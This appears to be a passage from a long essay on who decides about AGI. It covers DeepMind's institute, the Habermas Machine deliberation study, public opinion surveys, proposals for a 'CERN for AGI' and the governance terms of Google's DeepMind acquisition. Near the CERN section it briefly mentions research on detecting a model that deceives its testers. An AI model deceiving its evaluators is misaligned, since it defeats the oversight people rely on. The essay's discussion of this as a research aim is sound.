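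Discussion of risk has involved an even narrower group. When Google (2025) announced the technical safety plan that Legg co-wrote, it called the plan a starting point for conversations with "the wider industry". On the podcast, Legg set the threshold for withdrawing a system at failures beyond "what we consider acceptable". This is sensible engineering practice, but it leaves the company's employees to decide what is acceptable.

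The international standards Hassabis described to Perrigo in April 2025 would also cover the goals developers give AI systems. Such a standard would involve moral as well as technical judgements, and governments would presumably have to negotiate it. Hassabis did not say how their citizens would take part.

Governments have the most authority over how to share the gains, because they already tax companies and pay benefits. But if an American AI system replaces call-centre workers in Manila, most of the profit may go to a company that the Philippine government can barely tax. Companies also make some of these choices. DeepMind could have sold access to its protein structures. Hassabis told Stanford that giving them away "wasn't even a question" for him, partly because AlphaFold had learned from public data, and that Google's executives readily agreed. By his count, about three million researchers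 now use AlphaFold. The public benefited greatly from that decision but had no part in it, and other executives might have chosen differently.

The last row combines two questions. Most people would not want any authority, even a democratic one, to decide what values they should live by. But somebody has to choose how a model behaves when its users disagree about right and wrong. Iason Gabriel, a political philosopher at DeepMind, argued in a 2020 paper that this choice, and who gets to make it, is central to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He thought developers should build AI for a world in which people keep disagreeing, rather than look for one correct set of values. According to Robert P. Baird's profile of Gabriel, which a Chinese site published in translation in July 2026, Google now tells its models not to pretend to be human. That seems a good rule,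 but it is also a moral choice that Google has made for many users while the wider discussion of values has barely started.

### The DeepMind Institute

The DeepMind Institute, which Hassabis, Legg and Manyika launched on 16 September 2026, is their main attempt to start a public discussion of AGI. In the launch essay, they wrote that society needed "broad-based intellectual discussion and debate" to reach a consensus on the challenges and opportunities ahead. Curi (2026) reported in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that they expected the Institute's researchers to disagree and to change their minds as evidence came in.

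At launch it published the introduction and four other essays. One was Hassabis's essay from July, which had first appeared on X. Another was Shah and Dragan's argument for keeping AI reasoning readable. The remaining two dealt more directly with what society should decide:

- Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas evaluated eleven policies for managing the economic disruption that AI could cause. Imas is Google DeepMind's Director of AGI Economics as well as a professor at the University of Chicago, according to Patel, who also interviewed him about taxing and redistributing wealth from AI.
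- Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, wrote that if AGI is to transform society, "we must decide what transformations we want". Cave, who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, thinks it isn't enough to avert catastrophe. He proposes a practical and humble kind of utopian thinking that learns from the disasters of the twentieth century.

In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggested that AGI may come as a society of many AI agents rather than a single mind, and that people will have to learn to govern and live within such a network. If they are right, the question of when to release AGI becomes less clear, because many companies could each release a part of it without any of them releasing the whole.

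Curi reported that the DeepMind Institute aims to make complex research accessible to the public, which is useful because people can't deliberate about something they don't understand. But at launch the Institute's home page gave the public only essays to read, with no forum, vote or call for evidence. Most of the first authors worked for Google or Google DeepMind, though Cave was an exception.

According to the disclaimer, the essays are "conversation starters" and do not represent Google's official view. This gives the authors some freedom to make proposals that Google has not adopted as policy. Shah and Dragan, for example, could suggest regulation. But the essays also don't commit Google to anything. Even if every author agreed that a certain model was too dangerous to build, the company would have no obligation to listen.

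Experts the company employs may have more influence. When Google DeepMind advertised for a Chief AGI Economist in January 2026, the job included studying "the distribution of power and resources" after AGI and building simulations of possible economies. The advertisement said the work would inform the company's strategy, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). The company also invites outside speakers. The economist Tyler Cowen gave his third talk at its London office in July 2026, to an audience that included many philosophers. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) began by asking what would give people's lives meaning, and said he wasn't convinced that AGI was a well-defined concept. These are good ways for a company to hear from thoughtful people, including some who disagree with it, but the company chooses whom to hire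 and invite, so it is consulting a fairly select group.

### Earlier experiments with public deliberation

DeepMind had tried more open methods in the late 2010s, when it worked with the Royal Society of Arts (RSA), a British charity, on a programme that used citizens' juries. A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people, chosen to reflect the wider population, who question experts, discuss the evidence and make recommendations. The RSA's jurors considered when, if ever, organisations should let automated systems make decisions about people, for example in criminal justice. This question already affected people's lives, but it had little to do with AGI, and the jurors' recommendations did not bind DeepMind.

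The laboratory's researchers later asked whether AI itself could help people to deliberate. In October 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* in the journal Science. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who argued that legitimate agreement comes from free and reasoned discussion among equals. It works like this:

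1. Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts several statements that the whole group might endorse.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner.
4. The members criticise the winning statement, the system revises it in response, and they choose between the results.

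The method does more than summarize opinions because it uses a separate predicted ranking for each person. A model that simply averaged the opinions could ignore one person who disagreed with the other four in a group. The voting rule gives that person's predicted ranking the same weight as everyone else's, though it can't guarantee that they will like the outcome.

The 5,734 participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together afterwards. Tessler and colleagues analysed the wording and found that the successful statements included dissenting opinions while still respecting the majority. They then replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population.

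These results are encouraging, although 56% is only a modest lead over the human mediators. The researchers acknowledged that the system does not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Members also exchange text only with the machine and never talk to each other, which leaves out much of what happens when people argue face to face, such as learning that an opponent has had a hard life. A statement can also win support by being vague, since five people who want five different laws may all endorse "sensible limits on AI".

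In a 2025 essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler and other colleagues considered how such a system could be used more widely. They started from the old difficulty of including many people, treating them equally and having them deliberate well, all at once. A system that can mediate thousands of small groups simultaneously might help. But a Google system would be a poor choice to mediate deliberation about what Google should be allowed to build, unless outsiders could inspect and control it.

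There is no public sign that the juries or the Habermas Machine ever had binding power over a company decision. The Habermas Machine was a research project, so there was no reason to expect that it would. But although Google DeepMind knows how to run a large deliberation, it has not publicly used one to decide when to release a frontier model.

### What the public says when asked

Most people answer opinion surveys within seconds and without hearing the other side, so the results may differ from what they would think after deliberation, but they give some idea of where a public discussion would start.

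In June 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. Half were more concerned than excited, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives.

In a spring 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. In a British survey of about 3,500 people, published by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in March 2025, 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm, which goes well beyond consulting the public.

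Only one of these surveys came close to asking whether AGI should be built. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the unchecked development of powerful AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of those surveyed, 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, while 5% supported fast development without regulation.

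The 64% figure calls for some caution, partly because a campaigning group paid for the survey and partly because the figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI on certain conditions with people who would never accept it. "Until it is proven safe" is an easy phrase to agree with, and respondents may have had very different ideas of proof. Some might have answered differently if they had first heard from a cancer researcher who expected AI to speed up a cure, and others might have become more worried after talking with Legg for an hour. But the surveys broadly agree that large majorities in the US and Britain want somebody other than the companies to be able to say no.

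The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence, which appeared on 22 October 2025. Its signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is consent in the sense used above, because even if all scientists agreed that the technology was safe, the ban would remain until the public supported it too. The signatories did not say how much support would count as strong or whose support they meant, so it is unclear whether the condition would be met if, for example, most Americans were in favour and most Indians were against.

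Hinton and Bengio signed the new statement. Hassabis and Legg, who had signed the 2023 sentence on extinction risk with them, were not among the prominent signatories announced with it. This doesn't prove that they reject public consent, since they may have objected to a ban or thought that no ban could hold across rival countries. The statement also covers only superintelligence, so a company could build what Legg calls minimal AGI without breaching it. Even so, signing was a clear opportunity to say that the public should be able to refuse, and they did not publicly take it.

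### How much could a company do?

In defence of Hassabis and Legg, no company can bring humanity together to decide about AGI, and it would be worrying if one claimed to. If Google held a worldwide vote, it would choose the question, the experts and the date, and critics would rightly distrust the result. Governments have the legitimacy that companies lack. Two well-known scientists can raise the question early, explain why it matters and press governments to act. Both men have done this for longer than most people in their position, and Legg has done it with audiences, such as university leaders, who were not yet taking AGI seriously.

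This is a good reason not to expect Google to organise a global referendum, but a weaker reason for its leaders to stop at essays, because other companies have done more. In 2022 Meta, working with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, brought together more than 6,000 people from 32 countries to deliberate about bullying in virtual worlds. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI model, and Anthropic then trained a model to follow the result. Both companies kept the power to decide and chose fairly safe questions, but they showed that a company can put a specific question to a broad sample of people and use the answer.

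Google DeepMind's governance body already judges in private whether the remaining risk from a model is acceptable. The company could start by asking a citizens' jury the same kind of question, such as how much extra danger of an engineered epidemic, if any, is worth accepting for faster medical research. It would have to protect details that could help an attacker, and it might reasonably refuse to be bound by the first jury. It could still promise in advance to publish the jury's answer and to explain itself whenever it released a model that the jury's standard would have ruled out.

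## What would a CERN for AGI be, and could it work?

A CERN for AGI would be an international laboratory where leading researchers took the last steps to AGI together instead of racing one another. Hassabis has promoted the idea since at least 2023, usually in a sentence or two, but has never published a design. Several other people have published designs, which differ most on whether Google DeepMind and its competitors could keep building AGI once the laboratory opened. Hassabis has left that question open.

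### How the idea developed

Hassabis was chief executive of Google DeepMind when he made each of these remarks:

- **October 2023**: Shortly before the UK's summit on AI safety, he told the Guardian that the world should start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the evidence on global warming. He also hoped to see a CERN for AI safety and an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.
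- **August 2024**: On Google DeepMind's podcast, he called a CERN for AI the best path for the final few years of work on AGI.
- **Early 2025**: He gave his fullest version in an interview. A research collaboration would work at the frontier, an agency like the IAEA would watch for unsafe projects, and a body resembling the United Nations would give many countries a say in how people use AGI. Ibon (2025), in *AGI by 2035?*, mentioned the laboratory and the agency that April. In February he had told Axios that the world's record on climate change "doesn't bode well" for cooperation on AI.
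- **June 2025**: At the South by Southwest festival in London, he asked for "some form of international cooperation" and said that even this looked difficult, as AFP reported in The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’*.
- **January 2026**: At Davos, after saying he would support a pause if every other developer joined it, he described an "international CERN equivalent for AI". The world's best minds would "do the final steps in a very rigorous scientific way", with philosophers, economists and social scientists helping to work out what people want from the technology. A blog post, *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), reprints the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter.
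- **April 2026**: He told Fortune that "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity" mattered much more than the commercial race, and that it would be very hard in the current geopolitical climate.

Hassabis has consistently wanted scientists from many countries to work together as AGI gets close, but he has expanded the role he wants their joint laboratory to play. In 2023 he wanted it to research safety, which companies could support without giving up anything they sell. By 2024 he wanted it to take over the final stage of building AGI, which these companies are competing to do themselves.

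He also seems to have become less hopeful. At Davos he said the collaboration "was always my dream", and the standards body he proposed in July 2026 would leave the companies to build AGI themselves.

Hassabis hasn't said which countries would belong to the laboratory, who would pay for it, who would own the finished model or what would happen to the existing labs. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to join in 2028. By then, Google's best model would be running in phones, search and thousands of other companies' products. Would Google have to hand over the model's weights, or could it keep selling and improving the model? If Google could keep improving it, the race would continue outside the laboratory. If not, Alphabet's shareholders would lose control of one of the company's most valuable assets, and somebody would probably have to compensate them.

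The starting date is also unclear, because "the final steps" may only be obvious afterwards. Legg's minimal AGI could exist several years before a system meets Hassabis's definition. A laboratory that waited until everyone agreed AGI was close might open after a company had built something that could do most office jobs.

### Building, inspecting and assessing

The three organisations Hassabis has named do very different jobs.

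| | CERN | IAEA | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Builds and runs shared equipment for particle physics | Inspects nuclear material and promotes peaceful nuclear technology | Assesses published research on climate change |
| Who pays | Member states, roughly in proportion to national income | Member states, on a scale close to the UN's, with voluntary contributions on top | Mostly governments, voluntarily; the scientists who write the reports are unpaid |
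| Who decides | A council in which each member state has one vote | A board of 35 countries, and a yearly conference of all members | 195 governments, by consensus |
| What it can compel | Little beyond its members' contributions | Inspections in countries that have agreed to them; it can report breaches to the UN Security Council | Nothing |

CERN opened in 1954, after physicists such as Niels Bohr had lobbied European governments to rebuild the continent's science. Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, counted 23 member states when it assessed the idea of a CERN for AI, and Estonia and Slovenia have joined since. Each member state sends two delegates to the council, one for its government and one for its scientists, and the council decides most questions by simple majority. It can exclude countries from its work, as it did when it removed Russia's observer status in March 2022,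 but it has no power over physicists who work elsewhere.

The IAEA has more authority, but it is limited. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, under agreements those countries have signed. North Korea expelled them in 2002, announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency reported the problem but could not stop it. The IPCC does no research and has no inspectors. It is influential largely because governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the findings later.

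Suppose a company plans to train a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A panel like the IPCC could tell governments what researchers know about such models, perhaps a few years late. An inspectorate could detect the training and check it against agreed limits. A joint laboratory could only build a safer model, which wouldn't help unless people used it instead of the dangerous one.

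That is why the combination Hassabis described in early 2025 makes more sense than a laboratory alone. A careful laboratory also needs an inspectorate, or something else that keeps less careful developers from overtaking it. But inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting uranium. Inspectors could easily find large data centres because they use so much electricity, but couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were training a dangerous model or running an airline's booking system.

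The evidence panel is the part of his plan that has come closest to happening. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which many governments support, and the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Neither has any power over what companies build.

### Would the existing companies have to stop?

The Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the phrase "CERN for AI". The best way to tell them apart is by what happens to the companies already building advanced AI.

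Some designs would not restrict the companies. In July 2023 Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, published *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, which divided the work among four possible bodies: a commission to build expert consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to widen access to AI, and an "AI Safety Project" inspired partly by CERN. The project would give leading researchers a lot of computing power and access to advanced models to study safety. Hassabis suggested something similar three months later. The project would not build AGI or prevent anyone else from doing so.

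Ho and colleagues worried that such a project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where the most advanced models are. Chatham House shares this concern. A safety researcher at the company can warn an engineer about a strange result before a training run finishes, while one in Geneva may read about it a year later.

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the other extreme in October 2023: a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, that would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member countries would ban everyone else from doing so, although companies could still make narrow systems such as AlphaFold. This would prevent outsiders from overtaking the laboratory, at least if every important country joined. But it would also end Google DeepMind's main project or transfer it to the consortium, and Hassabis has never publicly asked for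 that. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately did not address whether such a ban was politically feasible.

The Future of Life Institute (2024) published a plan with a more specific means of enforcement. One international facility would train the most advanced models and share the results under the supervision of an inspection agency. Only countries that agreed to safe computing practices, and let others verify them, could import large numbers of AI chips. This could work while a handful of companies make nearly all the best chips. It would work less well against a country that can make its own, as China is trying to do. The US would also have to accept limits on chips that its own companies design.

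Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, has proposed something between these extremes. In Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, a small coalition of companies and countries grows until it leads the world in advanced AI:

1. The members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They work together on safety research and agree on a plan for going well beyond human-level intelligence.
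3. They carry out the plan.
4. They distribute the benefits around the world, mostly through smaller models derived from the most powerful ones.

Security comes first because a coalition that pooled its members' best methods before it could protect them would mainly help whoever stole them. Brundage also argues that each of the best security and safety engineers can currently help only one company, which may not have the most advanced model. By combining their efforts, the members could get far enough ahead to slow down when they needed to.

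This is probably the closest of the detailed plans to what Hassabis described at Davos. Its weak point is that the coalition needs to be well ahead before it can be careful. It would get that lead only if most of the strongest companies joined, and each of them has a reason to wait to see whether its rivals join first. Brundage acknowledges that his plan leaves open the same kinds of details as Hassabis's, including who takes part and how decisions are made, and he thinks the lack of a detailed plan is the main obstacle to support.

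The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes an institution with a different purpose. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) describes an institution for trustworthy AI that would also make Europe more competitive and secure. Programme directors would fund outside teams, as the American research agency ARPA did when it helped create the internet, while in-house staff would handle work that needed tight security. Member countries would keep ultimate control, and two expert boards would check whether the institution kept to its mission and how it scaled up and deployed its systems.

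The founding members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada, but not the US or China. American and Chinese companies would carry on as before, so this CERN would add another competitor to the race that Hassabis wants to replace with a collaboration. Petropoulos and colleagues could reply that Europe will have little influence over AI safety if it depends on foreign companies for the technology. That is a reasonable argument for a European laboratory, but it is more about Europe's influence than about safety.

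### What Europe has done so far

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a CERN for AI in July 2024 while seeking a second term. The Commission's main response was RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. Science|Business reported that, unlike CERN, it would be spread across the continent. The Commission launched a pilot in Copenhagen on 3 November 2025, calling it a virtual institute, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025). RAISE is meant to help scientists use AI on problems such as cancer and earthquakes.

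RAISE had €107 million in funding, according to Digital Watch's *EU invests €107 million in RAISE for AI in science*. That was less than half of one per cent of the €30 billion to €35 billion that Petropoulos and colleagues had estimated a CERN for AI would need over its first three years. Max Reddel, one of the blueprint's co-authors, complained that the Commission's strategy was "trying to do too many things at once". In Centre for Future Generations' *the RAISE trilemma*, he said Europe should choose between giving academics more computing power, funding ambitious research as ARPA did, and building a true frontier lab with its own staff. Science|Business' commentary *The European Commission is playing with words* described Europe as a "technological vassal" of a few American companies.

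The EU has since moved closer to building advanced models. In February 2026 the European Commission opened a competition to fund one project that would train a frontier model, according to its *Turning strategy into action* (2026). In July it invited bids for seven very large AI computing centres, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026).

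The nearest thing to a European CERN for AI is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries, including France, launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) describes an open, non-profit laboratory that will study new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. Governments and private partners will initially provide more than €1 billion, and the laboratory should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

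EFAI resembles CERN in being open, non-profit and international, but the countries involved are not trying to bring American and Chinese suppliers into a common project. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), presents it as a way to advance "sovereign" European AI, and Telecompaper says the countries want to rely less on those suppliers.

Its computing power is modest too. Le Fil IA reports 100 million AI chip-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop. Petropoulos and colleagues noted in early 2025 that companies such as OpenAI were already building clusters of more than 100,000 chips. It therefore makes sense for EFAI to look for new methods, since it can't hope to win by training a bigger version of everyone else's models.

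### The cost

CERN's member states contribute about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, or roughly $1.5 billion. Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91.4 billion, about 60 times as much. In February 2026, the company told investors to expect roughly double that amount that year. At the 2025 rate, Alphabet spends as much as EFAI's initial billion euros in about five days.

The comparison is rough because Alphabet's figure includes equipment for search, YouTube and its cloud customers, much of which has little to do with AGI. Members' contributions to CERN also cover salaries and electricity, which don't count as capital spending. But even if only a tenth of Alphabet's spending went towards AGI, that tenth would be about six times what CERN's members pay. The European blueprint would cost around €10 billion to €12 billion a year, which is far more than CERN costs and about a seventh of Alphabet's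 capital spending in 2025.

Governments could afford to match Alphabet's spending. They spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, and the $91 billion needed to match Alphabet is a little over 3% of that. But they would be asking taxpayers to pay for something that private investors are already funding, so they would need to explain why a public laboratory would do it better. It would be cheaper for companies to lend the project their data centres, but the laboratory would then depend on the goodwill of the companies it was supposed to replace.

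### Why AGI is not like particle physics

CERN's members pooled money to build something that none of them could easily have afforded alone. Some had smaller accelerators, and Germany later built a serious laboratory in Hamburg, but their strongest competitors were in the US and the Soviet Union. CERN was a way for Europe to catch up. In this respect the EU's plans are closer to CERN than Hassabis's version, which would ask the leading AI developers to join. Google can already afford to try to build AGI, and if it joined, it would have to share a lead that it has spent billions of dollars to get.

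The discoveries are also different. Nobody has made a weapon or a fortune out of the Higgs boson, the particle that CERN's scientists found in 2012. The laboratory's most valuable invention was the World Wide Web, which began as a way for physicists to share information, and CERN gave it away. AGI would have enormous commercial and military value from the start. An army could use it to plan attacks and find weaknesses in enemy computers, and a company could sell it to almost every employer. Governments would therefore care much more about who controlled AGI than they did about who had access to CERN's results.

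Under CERN's founding convention, the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must make its results generally available. A CERN for AGI could adopt the first rule but might be unable to keep it, because member states could put civilian research to military use at home. The second rule could be dangerous, because publishing a model's weights would give the model to the people Hassabis fears would misuse it.

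Brundage's partial answer is to keep the weights secret and be open about almost everything else. For example, the public should know who can change the model's goals, and staff should be able to expose false claims by their managers. He expects too much secrecy to make the project less secure, because fewer experts could find flaws in it, and to make other countries suspect that it was an attempt to get ahead of them.

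This is a good distinction, but it doesn't cover the training methods, which are useful to a competitor even without the weights. Brundage would experiment with dividing knowledge of these methods among teams so that no defector could take everything. He accepts that dividing it too much might leave outsiders unable to trust the project.

### Who would control it?

A single laboratory with the world's most capable AI would be extremely powerful. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought argued that merging Western AI companies would remove rivals that can keep one another in check, making it easier for a small group to seize power. They also doubted that a merger would ease the race with China, which might respond to a large government-backed project by speeding up its own. They thought centralising was probably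 a bad idea overall.

The usual reply is that power over AGI is already concentrated in a few companies, whose leaders the public can't vote out. Brundage says the project should answer to all of humanity, not to shareholders or the citizens of one country, because everyone is exposed to the risks. Chatham House says CERN's council could be a useful template, since giving each member one vote makes it harder for any government or company to take over.

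But a rule that protects small countries may keep the large ones out. If a CERN for AGI had 25 members with one vote each, 13 of them could outvote the US and China together on what to do with a model that American and Chinese companies had largely built. Neither government seems likely to agree to that. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation that began in 1964, dealt with a similar problem by giving members votes in proportion to their stake, which at first gave the American participant a majority. Such an arrangement might persuade the US to join a CERN for AGI, but China would have little reason to accept it.

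Rivalry between the US and China could defeat the idea. Chatham House notes that most leading labs are in those two countries, and that starting an international body is arguably harder now than it was just after the Second World War. Even then, an attempt to put nuclear technology under common control failed. In 1946 the US, then the only country with the bomb, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its weapons once controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the US to disarm first, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

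That precedent is discouraging because AI would pose the same problem of who goes first. An American president would want proof that Chinese laboratories had stopped before handing over American models, and China's leaders would want the reverse. Each country has also suggested an institution with itself at the centre. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation based in Shanghai, while Hassabis's July 2026 essay presented his US-led testing body as a starting point for international standards. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* noted that it was unclear why China would heed an American standards body.

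Supporters can answer that neither government wants to lose control of its own AI, which gives them a shared interest they didn't have in 1946. Rivals can also cooperate on science. CERN's physicists worked at a Soviet accelerator at Serpukhov from the late 1960s, during the Cold War. But nobody in Washington thought the physicists were giving away a decisive military advantage.

A laboratory that did only safety research would avoid some of these difficulties. For example, American and Chinese researchers could work together on detecting when a model is deceiving its testers, without showing each other how to make it more capable. Chatham House expects even this kind of laboratory to struggle for access to the companies' best models. Some safety research can also make AI more useful. This version is still the most likely to happen, and it is close to what Hassabis wanted in October 2023.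 But it would not take the final steps to AGI, and the companies could use its findings to go faster.

Some safety campaigners therefore think governments should first agree on limits for AI and create an agency to enforce them, and leave the laboratory for later. They say a new laboratory would be a couple of model generations behind the companies unless the companies paused, and that if governments could get them to pause, the most urgent problem would already be under control. This argument is a little too simple, because a pause would be easier to maintain if researchers had somewhere to continue the work safely. But it suggests that a laboratory should come with or after a binding agreement.

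There may not be time for either. CERN's founders signed its convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. If a CERN for AGI took as long, it would open at the end of 2030, at least a year after the date by which Hassabis now expects AGI. Chatham House notes that computing centres can grow much faster than particle accelerators, because their operators can keep adding chips, and governments could save more time by using the companies' existing data centres. But governments would first have to agree on members, votes and ownership, and there is no public sign that the US and China have begun negotiating any of these.

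## What limits on Google's control did DeepMind's founders seek, and what became of them?

Before Hassabis asked governments to share control of AGI, he and his co-founders tried to limit Google's control. When they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, Google promised them an ethics board and a ban on military use. Google also reportedly signed an agreement that would keep any AGI out of its sole control. The founders then spent years negotiating to turn DeepMind into something closer to a charity, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google now sells AI to armed forces, and no outside board is publicly known to have the power to overrule it.

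### The terms of the sale

Hassabis negotiated with Google for much of 2013. *DeepMind and Google*, an investigation by Hodson published in The Economist's magazine 1843 in March 2019, reports that he could have walked away, since DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power, and Hassabis expected DeepMind to keep running itself.

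Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders can't check the wording of the two promises. There is some evidence for the military ban, though. In 2025 Perrigo described it to Hassabis as part of a contract he had signed, and Hassabis didn't dispute that in his answer. It is still unclear whether the ban covered only weapons or also other military uses, such as payroll software.

The companies said so little about the ethics board that people soon guessed at its purpose. Lin and Selinger (2014), in *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, asked what had worried DeepMind so much that it insisted on one. They noted that Google had bought seven robotics companies in December 2013 alone, including Boston Dynamics, which had contracts with the US military.

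Details of only one meeting of outside advisers have become public. Elon Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had tried to stop the sale because he didn't want Larry Page, Google's co-founder, to control the future of AI. According to an extract in TIME from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Page then agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member. It met once, at Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and a few others attended. Musk came away thinking the council was worthless.

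Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine*, is more sympathetic to him. Hassabis had hoped to manage the risks by getting the best AI developers onto a single team, but Musk and Hoffman backed OpenAI, a rival laboratory founded in December 2015. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong *Book review*, Mallaby writes that they used what they had heard at SpaceX "to double-cross him".

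Both accounts could be right, since Musk may have found the council useless as oversight and still learned a lot from it. Either way, oversight was difficult in practice because few people took AGI seriously at the time, and those who knew enough to oversee DeepMind were also the most likely to compete with it.

It is also unclear whether this council was the ethics board Google had promised. When Hodson wrote about an Ethics Board in 2019, its members were still secret.

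### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson reported that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the purchase. Senior London barristers drew it up. The agreement prevented Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own, and put any core AGI technology that DeepMind developed under the control of the Ethics Board.

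These details come from one unnamed person familiar with the deal. Another unnamed source said that all three founders sat on the board. Hodson spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, but Hassabis declined to be interviewed. DeepMind neither confirmed nor denied the terms of the agreement. It refused to answer detailed questions and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

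If Hodson's source was right, the board would have had real authority over AGI, much more than most ethics boards have. But the agreement would have moved that authority from Google to a secret panel that included DeepMind's founders. Whether the panel counts as outside oversight depends on who the other members were and whether they could outvote the founders.

Suppose that DeepMind had built a system in 2019 that could do almost any office job. Google wants to sell it, and the board thinks it is unsafe. To stop the sale, the board would have to get past several obstacles:

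1. Somebody has to decide that the system is AGI, because the board controls nothing else. Google could argue that office work alone falls short of Hassabis's definition, and sell the system without asking the board.
2. The board needs a practical way to keep the system from Google. The model would probably be running on Google's own computers, where a legal right is not much use without control of the passwords.
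3. If Google goes ahead anyway, somebody has to sue. DeepMind is the obvious candidate, but Google owns it, and under English law a company's shareholders can vote out its directors. The new directors could drop the case, or agree with Google to cancel the contract.

Lawyers know ways around the third obstacle. The agreement could have given the founders or the board members their own right to sue, or required their consent to any change. DeepMind could also have put its technology in a separate trust. When the news agency Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave a special share to a separate company whose directors protect Reuters' editorial independence. That share can outvote all the others on certain questions, and the arrangement survived when the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters in 2008.

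Hodson's source believed that the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing. That belief would make sense if the agreement had a feature like this, but no public account mentions one. Even if such a right existed, a judge might order Google to pay damages rather than to stop, and money would be a poor remedy for the release of a dangerous AGI.

The founders also had few models to follow. Years later, Schuett's *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* still found only limited work on how to set one up.

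There is no public report of anyone invoking or cancelling the agreement. It may still be in force and could be invoked if somebody declared that AGI had arrived.

### The hospital data and the review panel

DeepMind's work in British hospitals tested outside scrutiny on a smaller scale. In September 2015 the company signed an agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust in the National Health Service (NHS), to develop an app called Streams. The app would warn doctors when a patient's health was getting worse, starting with sudden kidney damage. The trust gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients.

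In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data regulator, ruled that the Royal Free had broken data protection law, largely because it hadn't properly told patients how it would use their records. The ruling was against the trust, which was legally responsible for the data, but it also embarrassed DeepMind, which publicly admitted it had underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data.

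By then DeepMind had a health division, led by Suleyman. He had set up an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology, chaired by Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament. The panel published its findings, and its members could speak openly about what they saw.

One of them, Mike Bracken, left in December 2017. Several people told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. He had reportedly asked Suleyman to give its members the powers of non-executive directors, the outsiders who vote on a company's board, and Suleyman scoffed. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Huppert replied that the panel was in some ways more radical than a board, because his members, unlike directors, had no duty of confidentiality.

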